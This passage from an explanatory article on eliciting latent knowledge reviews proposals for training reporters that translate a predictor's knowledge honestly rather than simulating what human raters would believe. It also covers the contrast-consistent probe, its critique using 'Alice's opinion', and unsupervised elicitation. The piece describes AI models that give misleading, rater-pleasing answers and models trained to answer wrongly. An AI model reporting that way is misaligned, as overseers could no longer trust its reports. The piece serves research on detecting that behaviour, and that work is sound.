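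Another winner proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. In a series of thefts, the thief might put up the screen faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator's answer would then flip from "gone" to "safe", although events had hardly changed, while the translator's answer would stay "gone". But trainers would have to use the predictor's activity to measure how much events had changed, and this could mislead them. If the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" would barely alter the record even though it described a very different situation.

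Other winners proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions but no longer revealed what the camera would show. A simulator would then lack the video it needs. The compressor could get around this by simulating people itself and storing only their conclusions. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure this would be computationally feasible, and thought compression made dishonest reporting harder.

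The proposal closest to how developers already work was to train a series of reporters alongside increasingly capable predictors. At first, the simplest rule for a reporter to learn may be to translate what the predictor represents, and each later reporter would need only a small update to stay honest. This resembles the argument that simple aims learned early in training may survive. The proposal could fail if a predictor develops a second way of representing the world. The reporter would then need a new set of translation rules, and learning to simulate people instead may be easier. That reporter would be honest about whatever the predictor still represented in the old way and imitate people about the rest, so tests on familiar subjects could make it look more honest than it is.

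### Looking for truth without human labels

If human labels are the source of the mistakes, researchers could try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no, and fitted a probe to the language model's internal activity. If the probe gives the "yes" statement a probability p of being true and the "no" statement a probability q, the loss is

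loss = (p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Without the second part, a probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything. With it, those answers give a loss of 0.25, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.05. Reversing all of a confident, consistent probe's answers leaves the loss at zero, so researchers need some other way to tell which direction means "true".

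Across six models and ten datasets, this method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged wrong answers. The method assumes that a probe searching for a consistent feature will find truth, but it makes no assumption about raters' errors.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that this assumption can fail. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question, equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe that sets p = h and q = 1 − h has a loss of

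(h − h)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The loss is therefore zero whether h is the right answer or someone's opinion of it. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, such as whether she thought a film review was positive. The probe often learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. A probe could learn a rater's beliefs in the same way, since a human simulator that answers yes to a statement will also answer no to its negation.

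Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a richer test of consistency. Their method gives each question a provisional label and scores the whole set by

score = α × Σ log P(each label, given all the other labelled questions) − number of contradictions

where the language model supplies the probabilities and α sets their weight. The search changes labels to raise the score, occasionally accepting a worse set so that it doesn't get stuck. The researchers then train the model on the labels it has chosen. On tasks that involved checking mathematics, recognising common misconceptions and comparing chatbot replies, this worked about as well as training on the best available labels and better than training on labels from crowd-workers.

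These results suggest that a pretrained model can sometimes supply better labels than ordinary raters. But false beliefs can also support each other. If the claims that broken mirrors and black cats bring bad luck are both labelled true, a model can guess the label for the same claim about walking under a ladder. A set of superstitious labels could therefore score well, and the method finds the true labels only if they score higher. The method also can't find a concept the model doesn't have. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance.

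### Which remedies have faced systematic errors?

Most of the proposals for better labels and all the penalties on the simulator were argued for but not tested in the works that introduced them. The experiments with people involved a real systematic error, overconfidence in a model's wrong answers, which neither one-turn debates nor research guidance reliably corrected. The confidence loss almost completely failed in its hardest test, where each question included the simulated supervisor's verdict.

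The experiment with Alice was a similar test for label-free methods, because the text made both the right answer and a person's opinion available to the model. Researchers could test several of the penalties on models like those trained to give wrong answers for Bob. Because they would know the right answer to every question, they could see whether a penalty on computation time or late variables made a reporter more likely to give it.
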